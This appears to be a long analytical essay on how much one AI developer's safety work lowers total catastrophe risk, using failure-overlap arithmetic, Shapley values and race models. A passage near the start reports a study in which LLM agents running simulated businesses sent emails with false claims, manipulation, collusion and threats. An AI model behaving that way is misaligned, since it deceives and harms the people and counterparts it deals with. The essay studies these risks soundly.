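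Large differences in risk limit how much developers' failures can overlap. If A has a 30% chance of failing and B has a 20% chance, B can fail in at most two thirds of the cases where A does, so removing A's risk lowers the total risk by at least ten percentage points. Removing B's risk might not lower the total at all, because A might fail in every case where B does. Work at the more dangerous developer therefore has a guaranteed minimum value that work at the safer one lacks.

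A company's name may be a poor guide to how its next model will behave. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models running competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent each other, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. Individual models' rates ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, but the averages for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all fell between 11% and 15%. A model that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. This is only an association, but it suggests that failures could spread between developers' systems through contact, even if the developers trained them in completely different ways.

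All these studies tested models older than the leading ones at the end of 2026, and none measured anything close to a catastrophe. Still, they suggest that the developers' risks partly overlap. In the two-developer example, the gain from fixing A alone is probably below 16 points but unlikely to be zero.

### Which failures decide the outcome?

The product model also assumes that any developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe and that no developer's success protects the others. Other assumptions give very different answers. Here are the three developers from before, with own risks of 20%, 20% and 30%, when A halves its risk to 10%:

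| What decides the outcome | Survival without A's work | Survival with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one failure is fatal | 44.8% | 50.4% | 5.6 |
| Only the first developer to finish matters | 76.7% | 80.0% | 3.3 |
| The least careful developer alone decides | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| One success protects everyone | 98.8% | 99.4% | 0.6 |

Only the first developer to build a very powerful AI might matter, if that AI either escaped control or let its developer prevent later disasters. A developer's own risk is then the chance of catastrophe if it finishes first. The table gives each developer an equal chance of finishing first, so A's ten-point improvement lowers the overall risk by about 3.3 points. If A had an 80% chance of finishing first, the gain would be eight points, more than in the product model.

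If all three developers faced the same problem, and more care always meant a better chance of solving it, the least careful developer might decide the outcome. A and B would fail only in futures where C also failed, so making A safer would not improve the chance of survival. This is the complete overlap described earlier, but with unequal risks. Halving C's risk to 15% would raise survival by ten percentage points rather than fifteen, because A and B, at 20%, would then be the least careful. Attackers who always choose the easiest target could have a similar effect.

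If one success protects everyone, a catastrophe happens only when all three developers fail. The chance of that is already just 1.2%, so A's work adds little by halving it to 0.6%. If each developer's own risk were 80%, halving A's would raise survival by 25.6 points under this rule, compared with 1.6 in the product model. A pessimist should therefore value A's work very highly if they believe one success is enough to protect everyone, but not if they believe one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

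Overlap between developers' failures also has opposite effects under these two rules. Suppose two developers each have a 20% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 36% and the chance that both fail is 4%. If they always fail together, both chances are 20%. Anyone relying on one success to protect the world should therefore want the developers to try different approaches.

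Someone could reasonably be unsure which of the four rules applies. If they thought all four equally likely, they could average the gains and value A's work at about 2.4 points.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied similar rules for public goods, which benefit everyone, whether or not they contributed. They traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of people's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other important rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, which tends to happen when there is a single, overwhelmingly important prize that anyone's effort might win.

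Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with the defence of a city. Whether the city falls may depend on the lowest point of its wall if it has only one, but on the highest wall alone if it has several.

AI safety resembles a weakest-link good if the least careful developer determines the outcome, and a best-shot good if one success protects everyone. The product model is closer to the weakest link because every developer has to avoid disaster. But even a careful developer might fail through bad luck, so making it safer still has some value.

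Hirshleifer showed that people contribute too little under both rules, but that the problem is milder with a weakest-link good and worse with a best-shot good. With a weakest-link good, nobody can rely on the others, because one person's neglect would lower the result for everyone. With a best-shot good, most people can wait for someone else to act. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed these predictions in laboratory experiments.

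This is only mildly reassuring for AI. In Varian's weakest-link model, each party matches the others' effort up to the level it would choose for itself, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the limit. A careful developer has no selfish reason to put in more effort than a careless one. The parties can also get stuck at a low level of effort, like the airlines that don't screen bags.

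A weakest-link system needs every party to be careful. Varian finds that setting a standard of care and making anyone who falls below it pay works better than making parties compensate each other for every failure, because a party that expects full compensation has little reason to be careful. For AI, a regulator would have to enforce that standard before any disaster.

### Do more projects mean more gambles?

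Some people argue for fewer AI projects by comparing each project to a draw from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous AIs. If one dangerous AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, more draws mean more danger. If each project has an independent 20% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 20% with one project, 49% with three and 67% with five. The risk rises with the number of projects even if competition does not make anyone careless.

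Theft is another reason to want fewer projects. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects, the thief has to divide its effort, which might lower the chance to 33% for each, but the chance that at least one theft succeeds would rise to about 70%. In Varian's model, too, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, because it becomes more likely that one of them will find care especially expensive.

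People who favor having several projects reply that one good project might make the others safer. It could find and share an alignment method, show by experiment that ordinary training produces systems that seek power, or prove that a company can be both safe and profitable. Its AI might also help check other companies' systems. On this view, a world with five projects, two of which have solved alignment, is safer than a world with one project that has a 40% chance of solving it. That is true if one success protects everyone. But if any failure is fatal, the second world is safer, because it has a 40% chance of survival while the three projects that haven't solved alignment doom the first.

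The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a safe AI can defend the world against a dangerous one. Critics of having several projects doubt that it can, because destroying things is often easier than protecting them and a safe AI built three months earlier may not help much. They also doubt that companies will give their competitors valuable secrets. One defender of several projects concedes that the balance could reverse once AI is powerful enough to design weapons that could end the world. That seems right, because companies today can learn from a failure at one of them, but they would have no time to learn from an irreversible catastrophe.

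Projects can also check one another better when their mistakes differ. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues gave twelve models 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

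Choosing models that work differently can reduce the errors they share. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much structure the answers of 38 models had in common by testing how well pairs of answers compressed together as computer files. Pairs of models with less in common tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, although the relationship was modest. When five models voted, groups chosen for their diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. Several companies can therefore usefully check one another, but less effectively than their number suggests.

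### When does the danger from the others end?

The value of one developer's work also depends on what happens to the others after one developer finishes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries developing AI, one six months behind the other. Each goes through a dangerous period that starts when its AI can automate AI engineering and ends when that AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

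In the main version of the model, all danger ends when the first country reaches the end of this period, perhaps because it intervenes to make the other safe. Gan says plainly that this is an assumption and not a result of the model. In the alternative version, each country remains dangerous until it reaches the end for itself. The choice has a huge effect on the chance of catastrophe:

| What the countries do | Danger ends at the first arrival | Each country continues to its own end |
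|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

The leader's pause is therefore worth 51 percentage points in one version and 5 in the other, even though the same country makes the same pause in both. The inputs come from an illustrative scenario, so the figures are not forecasts.

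The gap is so large because in Gan's model most of the danger comes late, when AI systems are most capable. If everything ends when the leader arrives, the follower usually never reaches its own most dangerous stage. If the follower continues, it goes through that stage with safety knowledge built up at only half the leader's normal rate.

Even if the danger ends when the first developer finishes, the follower still matters, because it can cause a catastrophe before then. In the full-speed race, the follower accounts for 13 of the 80 percentage points of risk. Anyone who uses this more hopeful assumption to value a leader's safety work needs a reason to think the leader could make the follower safe, and would do so before the follower reached its most dangerous stage.

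## How should credit be divided when several developers act?

Suppose that A, B and C all make their systems perfectly safe, instead of only one of them doing so as in the earlier examples. If their own risks were initially 20%, 20% and 30%, the chance of survival in the product model rises from 44.8% to 100%. The three safety programmes together are therefore worth 55.2 percentage points. How many of those points should be credited to A?

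If B and C have already finished, A's work raises the chance of survival from 80% to 100%, a contribution of 20 points. By the same calculation, B can claim 20 points and C can claim 30. These claims add up to 70 points, but the three developers together raised the chance of survival by only 55.2. If each developer instead counts what its work would have achieved with the other two still dangerous, A and B can claim 11.2 points each and C can claim 19.2. Those claims add up to 41.6 points, which is less than the total gain.

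The two totals differ in how they count futures in which more than one developer fails. Without any safety work, 552 of 1,000 futures end in catastrophe. Exactly one developer fails in 416 of them, two fail in 124, and all three fail in 12. If every developer treats itself as the last to act, each claims credit for every future in which its own systems would have failed, so the 124 futures are counted twice and the 12 are counted three times. If every developer treats itself as the first to act, nobody claims credit for those 136 futures, because making one developer safe would not have prevented the catastrophe.

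Each separate claim can still be true. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post about charity, gives the example of a debate in which two of three judges vote for the winner. If either had voted the other way, the winner would have lost, so each judge made the whole difference. The mistake is to add such claims together, as a funder would if they read three companies' reports and concluded that the world had become 70 points safer.

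### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result so that the shares add up. List every order in which the participants could have joined, note how much each one adds on joining, and average. The average is the participant's Shapley value. With three developers there are six orders, and these are the points each developer adds:

| Order of acting | A | B | C |
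|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 11.2 | 14.0 | 30.0 |
| A, C, B | 11.2 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| B, A, C | 14.0 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| B, C, A | 20.0 | 11.2 | 24.0 |
| C, A, B | 16.0 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| C, B, A | 20.0 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Average | 15.4 | 15.4 | 24.4 |

Every row adds up to 55.2, and so do the averages.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the general formula. If v(S) is the result that a group S achieves and there are n participants, participant i's value is the sum, over every group S that includes i, of

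(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here |S| is the number of participants in the group, and the fraction is the share of orders in which i arrives immediately after the rest of S. For A, the weights are one third for acting alone, one sixth for joining B, one sixth for joining C, and one third for joining both. The number of orders grows fast, to more than 3.6 million for ten participants. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, which applies the same averaging to the causes of disease, suggests using a random sample of at least 1,000 orders instead of all of them.

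The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties that *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) lists. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the joint result. Symmetry means that participants who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares. The null player axiom means that a participant who never changes the result gets nothing. Additivity means that if a result consists of separate parts, a participant's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.

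Because of additivity, we can divide the credit one future at a time. A gets full credit for the 112 futures in which only A would have failed, half for the 28 in which only A and B would have failed and the 48 in which only A and C would have, and a third for the 12 in which all three would have. That makes 112 + 14 + 24 + 4 = 154 futures in 1,000, which is the 15.4 points in the table.

The averaging treats A as equally likely to act first, second or third. As a forecast, this would mean equal chances that neither, one or both of B and C have already acted. It also assumes that everybody acts in the end, since otherwise there would be no 55.2 points to divide. The weights come from the definition, so A would get the same 15.4 points whether B had just doubled its safety team or just dissolved it.

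A developer's credit depends on the order in which developers become safe partly because we measure credit in percentage points. In the product model, making A safe multiplies the chance of survival by 1.25, whatever B and C do. Because risk factors multiply in this way, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates Shapley values from their logarithms, which add. Dividing the 55.2 points in proportion to the logarithms gives A and B 15.3 each and C 24.5, almost the same as before. But finding how many more futures survive still requires converting back to percentage points, and the answer again depends on the other developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also averages over orders, because the share of racing risk due to each of two causes depends on which one the model removes first.

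### Sempere's case for maximising Shapley values

Some people want to use the Shapley value to decide what to do, as well as to divide credit afterwards. Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) argues that it is a better guide than counterfactual value when several people contribute to a result, because counterfactual value can count the same credit twice and lead to failures of coordination.

In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give away. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. All 15 units of the joint project would depend on each donation, so each donor can count 15 units for the joint project and only 10 for a separate one. Both therefore prefer the joint project, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. With twenty people, the same reasoning could produce one project worth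 100 units instead of twenty worth 200 in total. The Shapley value of Alice's or Bob's donation is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so comparing Shapley values leads them to the better plan.

Counterfactual values can also be zero for every contributor. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so if either had never lived, the world would still have had it. Each therefore has a counterfactual value of zero but, by symmetry, a Shapley value of half the total. The same would happen with AI if one safe developer could protect everyone. Survival would rise from 98.8% to 100% as soon as any of the three developers became safe. If all three did, each would have a counterfactual value of zero and a Shapley value of 0.4 percentage points.

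Sempere also applies the Shapley value to harm. Suppose ten people each copy and release OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, and the first release does all the damage. Each of the ten can say that the other nine would have done it anyway. The Shapley value divides the damage equally among them.

### What a decision-maker needs to know

The example of Alice and Bob is a weaker argument for Shapley values than it seems. If Bob is going to fund a separate project, Alice's $1,000 would produce nothing in the joint project and 10 units in a separate one, so counterfactual value also favours the separate project. If Bob has irrevocably paid into the joint project, Alice should complete it, because the world then gets 15 units instead of 10. Alice goes wrong only if she compares 15 with 10 without considering what Bob will do. Comparing the Shapley values of 7.5 and 10 could be worse, because it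 would lead her to abandon the joint project after Bob had paid for half of it.

Defenders of Shapley values answer that a payment already made should be treated as fixed, and that only people who still have a choice should count as participants. David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* accepts Toby Ord's suggestion that the method applies while the other agents' decisions are still "live". It argues that this covers most decisions by large funders, because other funders watch them and adjust the following year. AI developers are in a similar position. But if B will respond to A's choice, A needs a forecast of that response, and averaging over the orders in which they could join doesn't provide one.

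Manheim also imagines three teams trying to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%, so teams that count only the cases where they alone succeed might all give up a worthwhile project. Toby Crisford, a commenter, replied that 12.5% is correct for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. If the others might give up, the figure is higher.

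Crisford then worked through a case in which a success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected net gain is 2 with one or two teams, but 1 with three. With three teams, each has a Shapley value of one third, so if teams joined whenever this value was positive, the third would join and lower the total gain by 1. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, objected that a positive value shows only that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that a team would also consider other uses of its money. But in this case the third attempt is worse than doing nothing, even before other uses of the money are considered.

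Crisford proposes that the teams talk and agree on how many should try. A group that plans together can act as a single agent and compare whole plans by their results, without working out each team's share of the credit.

*Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the Shapley value as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. The value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by working together. AI developers often can't work together because they want different things. For example, one developer may care more about market share than about total risk. Calculating the Shapley value doesn't make a rival cooperate.

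Credit also depends on whom we count as one participant. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in 500,000 more. If the government is one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If we count ten government bodies separately, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000, although nobody has done anything differently. Sempere finds that the charity is more cost-effective than the government bodies in both cases. Still, a company's decision about whether to fund safety work shouldn't depend on whether we count each rival as one participant or as several departments.

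Shapley values are much more useful when someone has to divide a fixed total. Suppose governments offered $1 billion for each percentage point the three developers together added to the chance of survival, for a total of $55.2 billion. Paying each developer as if it had acted last would cost $70 billion, while paying each as if it had acted first would leave $13.6 billion unclaimed. Payments based on Shapley values would add up to exactly $55.2 billion.

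Courts face a similar problem when several wrongdoers cause one injury. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that a weighted Shapley value matches a two-step method in American legal guidance, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Weights also matter when assigning praise and blame to AI developers, because giving them equal shares for equal reductions in risk would ignore who created the danger.

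### What developers do together

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) had already attacked judging an act by its share of a joint benefit. In his example, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and lifting them out takes the weight of four people on a platform. Four people are ready to do it without you, and you could go elsewhere and save ten others on your own. If you join the four anyway, those ten die needlessly. Yet joining seems better if you count shares, because yours would be a fifth of the benefit, or 20 lives.

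In another version, only four people can help, including you, and all four are needed. You could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is 25 lives, but if you leave because 50 is more than 25, you save 50 people and let 100 die. The Shapley values in the two versions are also 20 and 25, because the rescuers are interchangeable, so choosing the option with the larger value would lead to the same two mistakes. Parfit concludes that we should do whatever saves the most lives. He sees no objection to counting each of the four necessary rescuers as saving all 100 miners.

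He also thought in 1984 that judging acts one by one could miss something. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither made things worse for him, given what the other did, but both surely acted wrongly. B and C could be in the same position. If A is already safe, there are still 60 of 1,000 futures in which B and C would each cause a catastrophe, and in those futures each could say that the other would have caused one anyway.

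Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He likewise thought people should do their part in a joint good if each believes enough of the others will do theirs. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) reports the philosopher Eggleston's objection that this makes mere participation matter morally, which would contradict Parfit's case against shares. Another philosopher, Jackson, denied that judging acts one at a time is a mistake.

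Parfit later withdrew the appeal to joint effects. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he argued that when one person asks what to do, other people's behaviour is part of the circumstances. Two people who each shoot without knowing about the other still act wrongly, because each has reason to think that their own shot will kill. If trying to bring about a joint good requires no sacrifice, even a slight chance that enough others will join in is a reason to try. If trying does require a sacrifice, that chance has to be high enough to justify the sacrifice.

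The difference is clear when a developer's work matters only if the others act. Suppose B and C are each certain to cause a catastrophe unless they make their systems safe, and A's own risk is still 20%. A's safety work achieves nothing unless both B and C act, in which case it raises survival from 80% to 100%. Its Shapley value is 6.7 points, because A adds 20 points when it comes last, which happens in a third of the possible orders. But if A sees only a 10% chance that both B and C will act, the expected gain from its work is 2 points. A would do better to spend the same effort on a common rule if that would raise survival by 3 points. Its own safety work would be the better choice only if the chance of both others acting were above 15%. The Shapley value would be 6.7 points whatever that chance was, so it couldn't help A decide.

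### If the other developers never act

If B and C stay at their original risks of 20% and 30% and never do any safety work, A raises survival by 11.2 points by making its own systems perfectly safe. This is the figure for a developer that acts first. The Shapley value of 15.4 overstates A's effect by more than a third, because it also averages over orders in which B or C has already become safe. The 20 points that A could claim by acting last overstate it even more.

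A defender of Shapley values could reply that B and C should not count as participants if they will never act. That gives the right answer, 11.2, because the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value when there is only one participant. But this requires establishing what B and C will do before calculating the Shapley value, and by then the counterfactual value is already known.

When A is unsure about the others, it can use probabilities directly. If B will make itself safe with probability p and C with probability q, independently of each other and of A, the expected gain from making A safe is

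20 × (0.8 + 0.2p) × (0.7 + 0.3q)

percentage points. With a 10% chance for each, the gain is 12.0 points. It comes close to the Shapley value, at 15.3, only when each has an even chance of acting.

The formula fails if A's work changes what B does. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024) describes the same problem in medicine, where estimates are biased if they treat smoking and blood pressure as unrelated causes of heart disease when smoking affects blood pressure. Suppose B becomes safe only because A publishes its methods. Survival then rises from 44.8% to 70%, and A's work is worth 25.2 points, more than A could claim even by acting last. But if A's progress leads B to cut corners to keep up, and B's risk doubles to 40%, survival falls from 44.8% to 42%, even though A is now perfectly safe.

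## What do race models say rivals will do?

When A becomes safer, B and C may change their plans in ways that add to A's gain or cancel it. Economists and philosophers study such reactions with race models, in which each developer chooses how fast or how carefully to work while its rivals make the same choice. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change on its own. No race model can forecast what a particular company will do, but the models can help work out when a rival has reason to respond to A's care by being more careful or by speeding up.

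### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that several later papers extend. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels have no effect on the outcome, so the model follows the earlier rule that only the first developer to finish matters.

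A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so skill matters more when μ is larger. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, which is a lot if μ is 1 and very little if μ is 20.

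Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. Against this, the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

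or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team expects to win less often. With five teams, a team pays for its own carelessness only a fifth of the time, but cutting a corner improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks and strong teams take small ones. If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. The runner-up can win by dropping its safety just below s − Δ, where s is now the leader's safety. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the runner-up will do it if s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore keeps its safety at or below Δ/e.

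With μ set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is harmful here because it gives some teams a reason to gamble. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to plan for an average race. If it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, it will be much more tempted to cut corners.

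In some cases, though, adding teams lowers the risk. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Public information can also be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low.

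In the public version of the race, a leader's extra care could backfire. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. The leader can raise its safety level to 0.3 before the runner-up would want to overtake it, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader raises its safety to 0.5 on principle, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. But this requires a runner-up that can see the gap, is sure to win if it closes it, and considers losing as bad as a disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could raise its safety to 0.6 before the runner-up would want to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the temptation to gamble when behind among pairs of human volunteers.

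### When luck decides part of the race

In a real research race, a team with a small lead in performance can still lose. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes this element of luck in its model of a race between two states. It calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning.

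Luck also changes how information affects safety. Two states compete less if they discover that their capabilities are far apart, since the laggard is unlikely to catch up, but they cut safety sharply if they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, the reduced competition from discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one. A race in which states don't know their own capability is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own.

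Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds of them as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 sped up the space race by showing the Americans that they were a close second. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent.

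Leading AI developers are only months apart, so if one publishes results that reveal how capable its models are, a close rival could take them as a reason to hurry. The developer could avoid much of this danger by publishing its safety methods without the capability results.

The same paper considers a race in which the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, which is closer to the product model. When states don't know their capabilities, enmity is at its maximum, and the winner's and loser's safety count equally, each state chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's counted. Being safer still slows a state down just as much, but the state now controls only half of the danger.

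### What a developer weighs before it slows down

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) replaces abstract scores with months and shares of computing power. Three developers go through the same dangerous period as the two countries in Gan's other model. Each spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses a constant share for capability research. The rest serves customers. A developer's payoff is

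e^(−total hazard) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance that no developer causes a catastrophe. It depends on total hazard, the danger accumulated over the whole period, and each developer's speed determines a third of that total. The second factor discounts the payoff by r a month for the T months the developer takes to finish. In the third factor, B is the value of a company that survives the period, Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is the developer's chance of winning that prize. A one-month head start multiplies the developer's odds of beating each rival to the prize by e^κ.

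Gan sets the prize at three times B, κ at 0.075 and r at 0.25%. Three evenly matched developers each have a one-third chance of the prize and an expected stake of 2B. Finishing a month earlier raises a developer's chance by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 5% of B, or 2.5% of its stake. Getting its payoff a month sooner adds another 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%. So a developer will wait a month only if its own delay lowers total hazard by at least 0.0275.

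Since the developer controls a third of the hazard, its delay can achieve this only if the same delay by all three would lower total hazard by three times as much, or 0.0825. Gan calls this figure the hurdle and quotes it as 8.3% a month. For N developers the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake, here one half. Of the 8.3%, discounting accounts for 0.25, ignoring the harm to the other two developers for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5.

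A common rule that sets one speed for everybody has a hurdle of only r, or 0.25%, while the racing hurdle is 33 times as high. The common hurdle is lower because somebody wins the prize whatever the speed, so the companies as a group gain nothing from hurrying towards it, and because a rule that moves all three together is judged by its effect on the whole hazard. A month's delay that lowers total hazard by 0.05 is therefore well worthwhile for the three companies together, although none of them would choose it alone.

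| What developers take into account | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and a third of the hazard their speed adds | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| The prize, and all of the hazard their speed adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and a third of the hazard | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule sets the speed | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

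The common rule lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. A government might not tolerate a delay that long. If the rule is allowed to add at most 12 months, the lowest achievable risk is 47%.

The inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would use exactly half their computing power for research. If the full-speed period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes that 50% share an equilibrium. Only the comparisons between the rows are results, and they rest on strong simplifications. In the model, developers choose one speed for the whole period, cannot adjust it in response to each other, and ignore losses outside their own companies.

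### Is the prize or the shared danger to blame?

The race differs from the common rule because it rewards speed and because each developer neglects the harm it does to the others. How much of the difference each factor explains depends on which we remove first, just as A's credit depended on when B and C acted.

The race carries 69 percentage points more risk than the common rule. Removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If developers first start counting all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the prize closes 65% of the gap. The prize and the uncounted hazard each make the other's effect worse, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard is far more willing to chase a prize.

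With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, the gap shrinks to 21 points and the prize explains less of it. Removing the prize first closes 69% of the gap, removing it second closes 20%, and the average is 44%. So someone who thinks AI is less dangerous would attribute more of the gap to neglect of the shared danger. Below a risk of about 12%, developers in Gan's model race this fast even without a prize.

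Publishing every capability discovery immediately would remove both causes. In Gan's model, developers then slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because nobody can get ahead by working faster and each developer is fully exposed to the hazard its research adds. Real open releases come late, omit a great deal, and reach foreign rivals that the model does not include.

### What happens when one developer slows down

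Gan calculates that if A alone adopts the common rule's pace and spends almost nothing on capability research, B and C respond by cutting their research from 50% of computing power to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring.

Most of this gain is A's own doing. Total hazard is 1.386 when everyone races and 0.060 under the common rule. If A slowed down and B and C carried on exactly as before, total hazard would be

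(0.060 + 1.386 + 1.386)/3 = 0.944

and the risk would be 1 − e^(−0.944), or about 61%. A's restraint therefore lowers the risk by about 14 percentage points directly, and the rivals' reaction adds another four or so. If A cuts its research only to 10% of computing power, the reaction is smaller still. The risk would be 69% without it and is 68% with it.

Based on these figures, the fixed-risk arithmetic seems to have been a reasonable first approximation, at least in this model. One developer's restraint achieves so little mainly because two dangerous developers remain.

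B and C react because A's withdrawal raises each one's chance of the prize from a third to nearly a half. This pulls them in two directions. They have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But the race has become an even contest between two, in which each month of lead shifts the odds more, and that is a reason to speed up. When one developer slows a little and the others are level with it, they slow down too if

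Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. It may seem odd that a larger prize makes rivals more cautious. The reason is that a developer with a good chance at a huge prize would lose that chance in a catastrophe.

With two developers, a small act of restraint by one always slows the other in the model. With three, it slows the rivals only if the prize for leading is worth more than three times B, the value of staying in business. The threshold rises to eight times B with four developers and fifteen times B with five. Gan's three-developer baseline lies exactly on the boundary, so a very small act of restraint gets no reaction, while a large one slows the rivals. Restraint by one company is therefore more likely to speed up its rivals in a crowded field, unless leadership is worth far more than staying in business.

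Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about one company's influence. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental work. According to a summary by their university, UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that can convincingly commit to more caution should cause its competitors to slow down as well, and this can leave every firm better off. Making that commitment convincing is difficult. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all developers to adopt the common pace would collapse because each would gain by breaking it.

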